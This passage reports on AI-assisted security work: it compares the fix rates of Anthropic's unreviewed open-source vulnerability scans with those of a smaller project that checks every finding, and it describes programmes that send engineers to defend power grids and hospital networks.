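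Free scans have the same problem. In October Anthropic began offering them to any open-source project that asked. By November it had sent projects 3,225 findings without an outside review, often because the maintainers wanted them that way. Cornelißen runs a far smaller scanning project that checks every finding and includes evidence that others can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% have been fixed, compared with 12% for Anthropic. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, and a small project can choose easier cases, but the difference suggests that careful checking is worthwhile even if it means fewer findings.

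Anthropic's newest programme comes closest to what the IAPS researchers asked for. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes it as a move beyond giving defenders access to models. Anthropic is sending engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists PwC among the firms helping and quotes a warning that these systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

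A company can add accounts much more easily than engineers, so its programme will reach only some of the operators that need it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for similar teams. They point to a US health agency that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. The agency's programme brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital technicians, and one team is building a simulated hospital network to test repairs before anyone installs them near patients.
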